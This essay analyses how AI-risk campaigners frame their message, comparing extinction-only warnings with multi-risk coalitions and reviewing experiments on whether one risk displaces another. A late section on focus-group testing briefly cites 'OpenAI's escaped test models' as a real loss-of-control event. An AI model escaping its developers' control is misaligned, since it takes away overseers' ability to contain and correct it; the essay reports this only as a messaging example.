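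The researcher Andrew Critch had a similar complaint about the term "long-term AI risk", which indicates when the danger would come but not how large it would be. In a forum comment collected in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, he said he had been pushing for about five years to replace it with "AI x-risk" (short for "existential risk"). For audiences who didn't know that term, he suggested "large scale risk".

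Advocates of a narrow message conclude from these episodes that a campaign should name extinction every time, because it can't control how other people use its name, and a broad name invites people with other concerns to use it. But a word that nobody else wants is not much use in politics, and few ministers would use "notkilleveryoneism" in parliament. Miller would rather name the demand than the danger. He considers the name PauseAI a safeguard against distortion, because it commits the group to a strong stance when it might be tempted to water down its message. Nobody could present a rule about labelling AI images as a pause, though opponents can still argue about what to pause and for how long.

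Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for a group that depends on a word whose meaning is unsettled. In *Conflationary Alliances*, he argues that big-tent politics tends to produce such alliances, "although not necessarily".

A campaign about extinction could lose in two ways by joining an alliance that hasn't defined its key word. The alliance might break up as soon as somebody drafted a bill and had to define the word. Or it might survive because its largest members wrote the definition, and the campaign would then have used its experts and reputation to support someone else's law. The campaign should therefore stay out of any alliance whose key word it won't get to define. One participant in the discussion with Miller thought such alliances were already backfiring to some extent under the current US administration, but gave no example.

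A coalition can be frank about its disagreements. The philosopher John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral views endorse the same rules, each for their own reasons. Critch warns that attempts at this also tend to become conflationary alliances. Members can check for this by trying to write their demand in words that a court could apply. A court could apply a rule requiring a licence for any company that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power, but not a demand for "safe AI".

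### The easy items on a list

Legislators like to show that they are doing something about AI, and a long list of risks lets them pick the easy items, as the Declaration's 33 principles do. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics, makes a version of this argument in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He fears that AI safety will become an "omnicause", a movement for everyone's grievances at once, and that extinction will drop out of whatever legislation passes. Demands that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. A privacy movement whose members think the extinction risk is nonsense has little reason to ask for a limit on computing power.

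Leicht rejects any popular movement, including one about extinction, because he thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague public support for regulating AI, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

Alex McCoy, who leads the left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. He is right that staying away doesn't remove the easy items from the agenda, since a senator can propose a bill on chatbots and children without help from people who fear extinction. But McCoy hasn't shown that demands about extinction would fare better inside a coalition. A coalition can press only so many demands, and its leaders will be tempted to drop the one that the fewest members care about. People who join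 because they fear extinction would be wise to agree beforehand on which demands the coalition won't trade away.

### Plain speech and a vetoed bill

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people take their cue from the speaker. If a campaigner seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat it as a shameful belief. If she raises a milder worry instead, she wastes the conversation, and the listener may sense that she is hiding something. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds about AI. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future systems might help Iran to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about something much bigger: superintelligence could wipe everyone out, and the process could start within three years.

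Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for enforceable rules. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been weakened further.

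Soares concluded the opposite. Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance had said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares took these objections as evidence that politicians saw AI as an ordinary young industry facing ordinary red tape. He also thought it looked odd for people who expected everyone to die to ask for annual reports. He admits that the episode can't settle the dispute, because he and his friend could each interpret it to fit what they already believed.

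In the discussion of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety argue about strategy, one commenter said that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and couldn't see which opponents it would have won over. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had told the drafters his version was less likely to pass. He had expected it to improve the public conversation and to matter more if it did pass, though he acknowledged that hindsight might have affected his memory. His friend judged the bill by whether it became law, but Soares also cared about whether legislators came away worried about extinction, which even a failed bill could help with.

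Soares's newer evidence was the reception of his book, which he says is blunt. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said he had no time. Nearly everyone they reached through a remote personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also reacted well. Soares also reports that famous strangers seldom answered, and that most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book in private.

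The endorsements suggest that serious people will listen to a blunt claim about extinction. But praising a book is much easier than voting for a ban, and the private praise from officials suggests that they know this. It is also hard to separate the effect of the wording from that of the timing. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out that courage might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025. The LessWrong commenter thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved.

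Even if Soares is right about courage, his argument counts against replacing one worry with another, and leaves open whether a campaigner should add a second. The guest who talked about Iran was presumably more worried about something else, whereas a campaigner who worries about both extinction and dictatorship can talk about both without hiding anything. Another commenter argued that someone who doesn't expect superintelligence to kill everyone can still say with conviction that the threat is real and that society should do more about it.

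MIRI is also blunt because it wants to fill a gap. It says many organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff privately agree with MIRI but water the message down in public. This is a good reason for one organisation to be blunt, but it gets weaker as more groups do the same.

### What a narrow warning leaves out

Candour can also be a reason to name more risks. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill says that several neglected subjects deserve far more work, including the welfare, character and persuasive power of AI systems, the concentration of power, and the governance of space. If he is right that these matter a great deal, a campaign that mentions only extinction may mislead people into thinking that the future will be fine as long as AI doesn't kill them. MacAskill makes the claim about neglected subjects, but not the argument about campaigns.

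But every message leaves something out. A cancer charity that doesn't mention heart disease misleads nobody, because people know about other diseases and hear about them elsewhere. A warning about extinction doesn't mislead either, as long as the speaker doesn't claim that extinction is the only serious danger or that obedient AI would be safe in anyone's hands. MacAskill's list would also make a poor speech if the averaging effect applies here.

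The duty to be honest therefore leads different speakers to different messages. MIRI's leaders think extinction makes most other problems with superintelligence irrelevant, so they can speak of extinction alone and still say what they think. To give the same message, MacAskill would have to keep quiet about things he considers urgent. A rule that every campaigner should speak only of extinction would require some of them to do what Soares calls cowardly.

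### Allies who don't believe in extinction

Campaigners for broad coalitions point first to the industry's money. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, claims to have raised $140 million, though it has reported only a little over $75 million. McCoy argues that the AI safety movement will never match this alone, so it has to ally with groups that can lend it their power. Many of those groups' members find the extinction argument far-fetched or have never heard it, and they won't join a campaign built on it. McCoy adds that the people AI already affects will fight hardest, which means organising around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

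PauseAI's defenders argue more bluntly that anyone who will protest only alongside well-informed people who agree with them has chosen small protests. The worry is that a large movement that misunderstands the danger will eventually demand the wrong thing. One defender answers that a pause is a big, stable target that would address most of the concerns people bring.

But a campaign that gains new allies can lose old ones. A reader responding to Transformer warned that the populist right could come to fear both extinction and mass unemployment, but would ignore them if they sounded like one more item in a left-wing omnicause. The reader argued that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. Some people who fear extinction also like the technology. In *Thoughts on the PauseAI protest* (2026), a first-time marcher in London expects superintelligence to kill everyone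 but is otherwise "pretty bullish on AI progress". He thinks complaints about AI's water use are dumb, and he left the march with mixed feelings.

McCoy believes that the allies, including people who warn of extinction, have been fighting the same problem all along. He calls jobs and data centres the "symptoms" and says the disease is unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate enormous power in their companies. This is good rhetoric, but it describes a different problem from misalignment. If the problem is that the billionaires are unaccountable, an elected government could solve it by taking over their companies and building superintelligence itself. Someone worried about misalignment would expect the government's system to be just as hard to control.

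### One set of rules for several dangers

People who disagree about the danger might still want the same laws. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that people concerned about existential harm and people concerned about other harms should campaign together, even if they vastly disagree about AI, because the actions needed are broadly similar. Several academics had already tried to bring the two camps together, but most had proposed narrower cooperation.

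Suppose a law gave an independent agency access to every powerful model before release. One team could check whether the model helps people make pathogens, another whether it secretly favours its maker, and a third how it talks to children. All three would need the same access and the same legal power to delay the model's release. PauseAI UK wants cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways reported to Britain's AI Security Institute. Such reports would likewise help both a bank that fears theft and a researcher who fears loss of control.

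The agreement weakens when the agency has to decide which models to forbid. An auditor who checks hiring software for discrimination might approve a model that can copy itself to other computers, because nobody asked her to test for that. The groups that built the agency would then have to fight over its criteria, its budget and who runs it. Even so, those who fear extinction would have an agency they could try to influence. It is harder to win the other groups' support for a ban on training larger models, because most of them can get what they want without it. The argument from common remedies is therefore much stronger for audits and reporting than for the measures that MIRI considers necessary.

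### Nearer harms as a way in

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but says that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer illustrates this with a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and the older child is thinking of leaving college for a building job. They all have reasons other than extinction to listen to someone talking about AI.

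In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller calls nearer risks, such as lost jobs and autonomous weapons, a "stepping stone", because PauseAI UK presents the risks as a single spectrum that people move along as AI becomes more powerful. These nearer risks are easier to picture than extinction, and he considers them important in their own right. A participant in the discussion on *yams's Shortform* suspects that many people ignore progress in AI because they assume it won't take their own job. If so, a message about jobs might reach people whom a warning about extinction does not.

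The argument for speaking of many risks depends on people who are drawn in by other risks coming to care about extinction. A PauseAI organiser who spent about a year on the question at first expected this to happen, just as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organiser then got PauseAI's material shared in a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but nobody took it up. Press campaigns about copyright also drew little attention. The organiser now wants the group to lead with extinction in everything it does, using current events as the occasion. For example, a protest about a promise that Google DeepMind had broken gave extinction as the main reason to care whether the company keeps its word.

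This evidence comes from one Facebook group and a few press campaigns, so it doesn't show that raising other risks never draws people into a campaign about extinction. Artists who want payment for their work may have had no use for a pause. It probably matters a lot how closely the other risk is connected to extinction. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, against its maker's wishes, a campaigner can move directly to misalignment. But a data centre that uses too much water is working as its owners intended, so the campaigner has to change the subject to get to extinction.

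### Power, jobs and the suffering of AI systems

Three of the risks a campaign might add to a warning about extinction affect that warning in very different ways, but people often discuss adding "other risks" as if it made no difference which ones.

| Added risk | Remedies it shares with extinction | How readily people believe it | Where it conflicts with the extinction message |
|---|---|---|---|
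| Power concentration | Audits for hidden goals, protection of whistleblowers, limits on the most powerful systems | Readily, when it concerns billionaires or surveillance | Fear of a rival's power becomes a reason to race |
| Economic disruption | Slower development, but not redistribution | Readily | Governments may settle for taxing AI and let it grow |
| AI welfare | Slower development, research on what happens inside AI systems | Probably not, for most people | Switching off or retraining a system might wrong it |

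The entries on belief are rough judgements, although Transformer reports that job loss and mass surveillance rank relatively high among the public's worries about AI.

Of the other risks, power concentration shares the most remedies with extinction, but it can also be used to argue against a pause. After Vance read AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, someone asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Some of Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, but Soares was pleased that Vance was engaging with the real issues. Campaigners who add power concentration to their message should probably say at once that this risk requires limits on every country, or listeners may conclude that their own country should build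 superintelligence first.

Economic disruption is easy to explain, but its usual remedy, redistribution, could divide the people the issue attracts. The reader who warned about the populist right said it would be horrified by, among other things, permanent state payments with no way for people to improve their situation through their own hard work. A campaign that attracts such voters by talking about lost jobs could lose them again by proposing redistribution. The campaign would do better to ask for slower development, which people on the left could support too.

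AI welfare is probably the hardest of the three to add. Someone who believes that AI systems may suffer could readily sign a call for a pause, but she may be less willing to support the rest of the safety programme. Safety researchers want to be able to test a system with false scenarios, change its goals and shut it down, and all of these seem harder to justify if the system can suffer. A careful speaker could explain how to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of AI suffering, but probably not in five minutes with a legislator who knows little about AI.

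### An invented example

The dispute between MIRI and the coalition builders is partly about arithmetic, which is easier to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a narrow message about extinction reaches 20% of voters and a broad one about several risks reaches 50%. The narrow message persuades a larger share of the people it reaches, and this advantage is greater for a drastic measure, such as a ban on superintelligence, than for a modest one, such as a duty to report incidents. For simplicity, assume that nobody supports either measure without hearing a message.

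| Message | Voters reached | Support for the drastic measure | Support for the modest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20% | 60% of those reached, or 12% of all voters | 90% of those reached, or 18% of all voters |
| Broad | 50% | 20% of those reached, or 10% of all voters | 80% of those reached, or 40% of all voters |

With these figures, the narrow message is better for a campaign that wants a ban, and the broad one is far better for a campaign that wants incident reports. The first result would reverse if the broad message persuaded only 25% of its audience to back a ban instead of 20%. The second would hold under almost any reasonable change, because the narrow message couldn't get past 20% even if it persuaded everyone it reached.

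The campaigns could also have a different organisation send each message. Support for the ban would then be between 12% and 22%, depending on how many people both messages persuaded. This assumes that neither message makes the other less persuasive.

None of these figures is close to a majority, so a ban would have to come from supporters who cared enough to be disruptive, or from legislators who were themselves convinced. MIRI is mainly trying to reach legislators and their staff. A few dozen well-briefed members of a parliament might matter more than whether the figure among voters is 10% or 12%.

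The comparison changes again if a message about extinction follows the broad one. After the broad message, 40% of all voters have started to listen but don't yet support a ban. If the follow-up persuaded one in twenty of them, support would rise from 10% to 12%, the same as with the narrow message. But if talking about jobs first makes people less willing to hear about extinction, the follow-up may persuade fewer than that, and may even lose some of the 10% who already supported the ban.

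## Experiments on whether one risk pushes another out of mind

An experiment could test whether talk of jobs makes people less willing to hear about extinction. The closest so far, by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the opposite worry, that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms.

### What five headlines changed

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

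Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

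Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened. The February experiment asked about capability, the May one about likelihood and impact, and the June one about all three. The table shows how people who read the existential headlines differed from people who read nothing.

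| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| June | The same | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| June | The same | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| February | AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| June | The same | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
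| June | The same | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| May | Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June | The same | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| May | Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | The same | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a result seriously when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the two adjusted the P values upwards.

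The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of present harms mostly rose slightly or stayed about the same. The exception was in May, when people who had read about existential threats gave ratings 0.42 points lower for how much present harms would matter if they occurred. That drop is about 5% of that question's scale, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment.

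The drop did not reappear in June, but the June experiment wasn't an exact repeat. Half the people in May were British, and the published estimate combines the two countries, so Britons may have reacted differently. In May each person rated one statement of each kind, whereas in June everyone rated all of them and could compare the harms. The June result deserves more weight because the sample was larger, but anyone who cites the study as proof that displacement never happens should mention the May result.

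The June figures come fairly close to showing that there was no drop, at least on these questions, which is stronger than failing to find one. A rough calculation from the published estimates and P values suggests that the data are hard to reconcile with an average drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales.

Most of these questions are about belief rather than worry. Ratings also let people mark every risk as serious, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the risks and to say whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article gives no estimates of how the headlines affected either answer. They report more generally that people still gave present harms top priority after reading about existential threats.

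The experiments are also short. Participants read five headlines in an online survey, far less than three years of news coverage, and answered without hearing from anyone on the other side. In a University of Zurich press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of present ones. The word "automatically" seems about right, because the study is good evidence that reading about extinction does not immediately make people doubt that AI causes other harm.

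### The same question in reverse

Campaigners who want to speak only of extinction need to know whether messages about present harms make people take extinction less seriously. In the Zurich experiments, people who read about present harms also rated existential risks, so a researcher could test a version of this question by comparing their ratings with those of people who read nothing.

The article estimates only the effects of the existential headlines, so it doesn't report the result of that comparison. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data and code, so anyone with some statistical training could run it. Oddly, the people arguing about message discipline don't seem to have done so.

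The reverse effect need not also be zero. People in the June experiment thought present harms much more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. Most of them had probably heard about job losses and misinformation many times, so five headlines about something else were unlikely to change their opinion of those harms. Beliefs about extinction may be much less settled, and so easier to move in either direction.

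*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, mixes up the two directions. It argues that campaigns should lead with harms closer to home because the concerns "stack", and cites Hoes and Gilardi's finding as good news. But that finding suggests that talk of extinction won't hurt campaigns about present harms. The essay's proposal depends on the reverse, that a campaign about data centres and children won't make people less receptive to a later warning about extinction.

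Even the missing comparison would not test a multi-risk message, because no group read about both kinds of risk. A campaigner deciding whether to mention jobs in a speech about extinction needs to know how people respond when they hear about both.

### Searches, grants and laws

An experiment on individuals can't show whether talk of extinction takes newspaper space, grants or legislators' time away from other problems. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for signs of this in late 2023, after months of publicity about extinction. He considered laws, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics researchers, grants to their organisations and the history of environmentalism, and concluded that talk of extinction had probably not drawn attention or money away from present harms.

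Laws and grants gave easily checked evidence that extreme AI risks had not crowded out other concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. The best evidence that extreme risks were crowding out others was Britain's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers. Grunewald thought this natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit spends little time on litter.

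In his analysis of Google searches, he tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction from AI rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. For most of the other topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

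These estimates assume that nothing else pushes the different kinds of search up or down together, an assumption Grunewald himself calls inaccurate. A lawsuit, a new chatbot or a quiet news week could move them together. His model also implied that interest in extinction slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. That is hard to believe and suggests that the estimates are noisy.

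A bigger problem with the simple before-and-after comparisons is that ChatGPT had made almost everything about AI more popular. Suppose it doubled the attention that algorithmic bias received, from 100 to 200, and talk of extinction then took away a tenth of that. Attention to bias would still have risen from 100 to 180. Grunewald's evidence therefore makes a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but it can't rule out that interest would have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Grants also take months to arrange, so some of the money he counted may reflect decisions funders made before the subject became popular.

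*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds examples but no new statistics. It divides critics' claim that extinction is a distraction into four steps: talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each step, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. For instance, investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction.

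They accept that there could be some trade-offs. A regulator worried about bias might put effort into cleaning the data that developers train their systems on, while one worried about a hostile superintelligence might think that a waste of time. But they find the distraction argument largely unsupported, and they rely on Grunewald to assess its broader claims. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the argument being wrong.

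Swoboda and colleagues use an example from California to show that present harms still get attention. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk, and signed several bills about deepfakes and other present problems. MIRI would also predict this pattern if politicians prefer the easy items. But one governor's choices can't show that the deepfake bills caused the veto, and he might well have vetoed SB 1047 without them.

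Some critics have changed their minds, including Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the 2023 attacks on the extinction statement. He has since said publicly that he was wrong to think talk of extinction would distract from other risks. He thinks the feared harm has not appeared in either individual opinion or the coalitions that influence policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, is more cautious about the effect on policy. It counts the Zurich study as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

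### A finite pool of worry

The idea that worries compete is much older than the argument about AI. The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the phrase "finite pool of worry" in a 2006 article about why global warming did not frighten people more. In one of her examples, when a forecast made farmers in Argentina worry more about the climate, they worried less about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

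The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much harsher test, because it frightened almost everyone at once. If worry is finite, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply in 2020. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) compared the answers that the same 1,858 British people gave in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that their concern had fallen.

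Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, using surveys from the United States, Italy and China. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change as well. But on Twitter, people posted less about climate change as they posted more about COVID-19. Worry about one danger seemed to spread to the other, even though attention was limited.

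This distinction between worry and attention probably matters more for the AI debate than whether worry is finite. A member of parliament could be as afraid of superintelligence as she was last year and do nothing about it, because a bill on chatbots and children has taken up all the time she has for AI. A survey of her worries would not detect this displacement. So the pandemic studies are some reassurance to campaigners who fear that a broad message will make the public less afraid, but much less to those who fear that it will use up a legislature's time.

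The comparison with AI isn't exact, since the pandemic and climate change are separate subjects with separate experts and ministries, while AI risks fall under one heading and often go to the same committee. A hearing about chatbots might take time from a hearing about extinction, or it might be the only reason the committee has any staff who understand the technology.

### When a weak item drags down a list

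Even if hearing about one risk doesn't push another out of mind, a speech that lists several risks could be less persuasive than a speech about the strongest one alone. Suppose an audience would rate the danger of extinction at 9 out of 10, job losses at 6 and the suffering of AI systems at 3 if it heard about each separately. If people add these ratings together, a speech covering all three scores 18, twice as much as a speech about extinction alone. If they average the ratings, it scores 6, a third less than extinction alone.

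Norman Anderson, a psychologist who studied how people form impressions from lists of traits, suggested in the 1960s that people do average, but include their starting opinion. Suppose listeners start at 0, because they have never worried about AI, and give that starting point the same weight as one item. Extinction alone then scores 4.5, the average of 9 and 0, rather than 9.

| How people judge | Extinction (9) | Adding jobs (6) | Adding AI suffering (3) |
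|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| They average the items | 9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| They average the items and a starting opinion of 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Under the third assumption, mentioning jobs helps a little and adding AI suffering cancels the gain. Campaigners who cite averaging to justify naming one risk usually have the second row in mind. For an audience that starts out indifferent, a second strong item could be worth including even though it is weaker than the first.

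The experiments suggest that people average strong and weak evidence together more than they realise. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), in *The Dilution Effect*, asked people to make predictions about others from short descriptions, such as whether a man was likely to abuse a child. People made less extreme predictions when the telling facts came with irrelevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) later found that the effect was stronger when people expected to have to justify their judgements. This suggests that legislators, who constantly have to justify theirs, may not ignore the weak parts of a briefing.

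*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) studied items that were weak but still relevant, which is closer to the case of AI risks. It found that buyers would pay less for an iPod with a cover and a free song than for one with just the cover. People choosing a punishment for littering thought that a $750 fine plus two hours of community service was harsher than the fine alone. But when other people were shown only one of these penalties, those who saw the combination rated it as milder than those who saw the fine alone. People who put a package together want to add things to it, even though those who receive it judge it by the average of its parts.

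Campaigners choosing between a short speech and a long one are in the presenter's position because they can see both. The long speech looks stronger to them because it contains everything in the short one. Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014) argued in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* that this kind of comparison fully explains the paradox. They found that presenters and judges differed because of seeing the packages side by side, not because of their roles. The paradox still matters for campaigners, since a legislator hears only one speech. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) mostly replicated a closely related result, in which people who see only one set of crockery value a small intact set more than a larger set that includes some broken pieces.

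The closest study to one on listing many AI risks is about drug advertisements. In the United States these have to mention side effects, and some list minor ones beside heart attacks and strokes. In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) found that people who read lists with the minor side effects included judged the side effects less severe overall and found the drug more appealing, even though the risks were to themselves.

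Some evidence also favours adding arguments. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students who believed the exam wouldn't affect them agreed more when there were more arguments, whether the arguments were good or bad. Those who expected to sit it paid attention to quality, and adding weak arguments did not persuade them. A voter glancing at a leaflet about AI may be more like the first group, and a minister deciding whether to ban a technology more like the second. If so, a long list of risks would suit a leaflet better than a ministerial briefing.

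Extinction may not be the strong item, though. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought it much less likely than present harms and no more significant in its impact. If an audience rates job losses at 8 and extinction at 4, and averages the two, a jobs campaigner has a reason to leave extinction out, while an extinction campaigner has a reason to include jobs. Advocates of message discipline tend to rely on their own ratings rather than the audience's, and they are unusually convinced that extinction deserves a high one.

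Averaging is also different from displacement. A listener might rate the whole speech a 6 and still rate extinction a 9. The lower overall rating would matter if the speaker wanted her to support a general demand, such as stricter laws on AI, because her opinion of the overall case could decide whether she supports it. It would matter much less if the speaker wanted her to believe in one particular danger.

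### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see either a message about extinction alone or one about extinction and other AI risks, though several have come close. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that varied the emotional tone of articles about existential risk, from doom to hope, but not the number of risks. Other studies compare messages about different risks. In one of these, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), messages about jobs and children did better than messages about existential risk, but that result doesn't show whether a message about extinction does better when it also mentions jobs.

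Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing a multi-risk message. In July and August of that year, Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turning to OpenAI's escaped test models, and only then to future catastrophes.

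Engagious found that this worked with all four kinds of people. The escape is a sensible bridge because it is both a real event and an example of losing control. But dial tests measure how people feel about a message while hearing it. They do not show what those people would have believed a month later, or whether a speech that began with the escape and left out the data centres would have impressed them just as much.

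A proper test would need at least five groups. The first would read a neutral article about AI. The second would read a 100-word passage on extinction, and the third a 300-word version of it. The fourth would read the 100-word passage followed by 200 words on other risks, and the fifth would read the same text with the other risks first. Comparing the fourth group with the second would show the effect of adding other risks to the warning. Comparing the fourth with the third would show whether a campaigner with limited time, as in a five-minute meeting, should spend all of it on extinction.

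The researchers should also randomly vary which risks they add, because mentioning job losses and mentioning the suffering of AI systems might have opposite effects. They would have to ask about extinction separately from the overall case for strict laws, since the theories make different predictions about each.

| If people | Overall case for strict laws, after the list | Belief and worry about extinction, after the list |
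|---|---|---|
| Add | Stronger | No change |
| Average | Weaker | No change |
| Let one risk displace another | Either | Lower |
| Let worry spread between risks | Stronger | Higher |

To measure salience, the researchers could ask people several weeks later what worries them most about AI and count how many mention extinction. To measure mobilisation, they could offer two petitions, one for a ban on superintelligence and one for general safety rules. If the list of risks won more signatures for the rules but fewer for the ban than the message about extinction alone, each side of the argument would be right about the outcome it cares about.

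The experiment would be a manageable size. To have a good chance of detecting a difference in worry of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small but would matter in a national campaign, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. Detecting an effect on signatures would take more people, because most participants won't sign anything. The researchers would need about 3,800 in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, and more to allow for those who don't answer the later survey.

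Legislators are harder to study because there are so few of them. ControlAI could randomly open each briefing with either extinction or a nearer harm, then record which lawmakers later sign its statement. With 140 lawmakers split evenly, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 24 percentage points, for example 38% signing after one opening and 62% after the other. ControlAI would also have to give half the lawmakers the version it believes is worse, which it may be unwilling to do if it thinks time is running out.

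## Message tests of which AI risks move people to act

Until someone runs that experiment, campaigners have only several smaller tests. Most compare how messages about different AI risks affect people's willingness to sign a petition, contact a politician or support a law. Extinction came last in two of them, and advocates of a broad message have cited the results. Taken at face value, though, those results favour replacing extinction with another risk rather than talking about both.

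### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

In October 2025 three organisations asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative. The organisations were the campaigning agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public more involved in AI policy. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, names no outside funder.

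The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Survey researchers like this method, called maximum difference scaling, because it makes people choose between messages. People who rate messages one at a time tend to rate nearly all of them highly.

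The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract how often people picked a message as the worst from how often they picked it as the best. A message that 40 people in 100 chose as best and 15 chose as worst would score +25. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to about zero, and some would fall below zero even if every message were very persuasive.

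Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk ranked last. The three extinction messages were therefore less appealing than the others tested, but the test can't rule out that they would move some people. When a campaigner talks to someone alone, a message about extinction doesn't have to compete with one about jobs.

The respondents were also only predicting their own behaviour, since the survey didn't include anything for them to sign. Focus groups described in the same paper cast some doubt on the winning theme, jobs. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who think this way could choose the jobs message every time without ever writing to a politician.

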